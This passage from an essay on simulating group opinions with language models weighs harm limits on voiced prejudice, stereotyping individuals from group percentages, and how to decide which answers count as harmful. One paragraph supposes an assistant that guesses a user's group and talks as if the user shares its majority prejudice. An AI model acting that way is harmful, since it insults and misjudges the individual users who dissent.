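The separation fails completely in simulated dialogue, where characters have to speak. If a researcher simulates a residents' meeting with ten members of C, each answering independently, a majority would object to the neighbour in 63% of meetings at the real rate of 60%, but in only 0.6% with a 20% limit. Meister and colleagues suggest drawing answers from the stated percentages with a separate random sampler. That would give the right number of objectors, but the model would still have to write what they say. Someone training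 housing officers to handle such meetings needs those lines, and a limit on voiced prejudice would remove them.

### Right percentages, wrong individuals

Even an accurate figure for a group can misrepresent its members. If a model answers for each member of C at the correct rate of 60%, it wrongly attributes the objection to 60% of the members who would not object, or 24% of the whole group. A model that always gave the majority answer would attribute it to all 40% who disagree, so matching the distribution is an improvement, but the group label can't be used to identify which members hold the view. The label also doesn't show where most of the prejudice is. In the neighbour example, 59% of the people who object are in A and B.

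When the percentages are wrong too, the result is a stereotype in the ordinary sense. In the book test, 13% of the answers from models playing Democrats were "very unlikely" to read a book, compared with 33% of the answers from real Democrats. Showing the models the group's real answers to five similar questions greatly reduced this error. Doing so would not solve the problem of individual members, which remains even when the group's percentages are exactly right.

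The harm depends on how people use the output. A table that gives both the 60% and the 40% describes disagreement within C. But if an assistant infers that a user belongs to C and talks as if they share the majority's prejudice, it insults users in the 40%. Developers can avoid this by conditioning on group labels only to answer questions about the group, never to guess what one person thinks.

A group may also object to having its opinions modelled at all. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many communities, particularly Indigenous ones, don't want their opinions collected to train AI systems. A worst-group objective puts extra pressure on them, because when a model fits a small group poorly, developers have a reason to collect more of that group's data.

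### Deciding which answers are harmful

A harm limit requires people to mark which answers are harmful, and they will disagree, as men and women did when rating toxicity. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* points out that even methods designed to broaden the range of views must define which views are "in bounds".

The simplest procedure is a fixed list of harmful views that the developer publishes before training. Anyone can inspect it, and it applies the same standard to every group's answers, but it can become outdated. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, imagines that researchers had built a widely used AI in 1956 and aligned it with their own values, which would seem repressive today. Even a list based on majority US opinion in 1990 might not have marked opposition to a relative marrying a Black person as harmful.

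Under rights-based limits, an answer would count as harmful if it denies people equal standing, however many respondents choose it. Chang cites *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny a mother custody of her child because she had married a man of another race. The court accepted that private prejudice may be beyond the law's reach but held that the law must not give effect to it. That principle fits the distinction between recording an opinion and acting on it. But rights differ between countries and mostly govern conduct, so someone still has to decide which survey answers violate them.

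Public procedures let more people take part in that decision. In Freedman's system, a jury of small models, each representing one person's preferences, ranks possible replies, and a voting rule selects the winner. Other people can inspect the votes. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting, because language models often produce several similar replies that would otherwise split the votes of like-minded jurors. When values change, developers collect a few new judgements and add new jurors without retraining the whole system. In Freedman's tests with simulated jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, both the choice of jurors and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

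Voting on its own may fail the people a harm limit should protect. In the earlier variant of the neighbour example where C is the least prejudiced group, 50.5% of the population say yes, so these objectors would win if they voted against marking their own answer as harmful. Discussion might change some votes. Goodin describes Thai village meetings where community interests became more important to people during discussion, and they voted differently on public works from how they had said they would. But this is very weak evidence about how discussion would affect votes on racial prejudice.

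Combining these approaches seems more defensible than relying on any one of them. Rights would settle the clearest cases, such as answers that deny a race equal standing, and no vote could remove those answers from the list. A public panel that included members of the targeted groups could discuss the rest. The developer would publish the list with reasons and a review date.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

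Several of these disputes are partly empirical. An experiment could give charities simulations with and without a harm limit and compare the resulting plans with plans based on real surveys. Another could test whether people who read "60% of group C object" treat individual members worse, and whether adding "40% do not" prevents it. Researchers can also measure whether prejudiced replies change users' opinions. Tomašev and colleagues cite a randomised experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy, so some effect is plausible.

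Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same results. People could agree that a limit hides the view of C's majority and still disagree about whether an assistant should ever voice it. Even if they agree that a group label predicts an opinion fairly well, they could disagree about whether using the label wrongs the members who dissent. Who should have the authority to mark an answer as harmful is also a moral and political question.

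People sometimes disagree about whether the facts matter at all. The philosopher R. M. Hare, whose argument Chang discusses, would count even the desires of Nazis, because he thought that in reality those desires would never be strong enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang replies that they would outweigh it if there were enough persecutors and few enough victims. Hare's defence therefore depends on the numbers, while Dworkin would exclude such desires whatever the numbers are, because of the contempt behind them.
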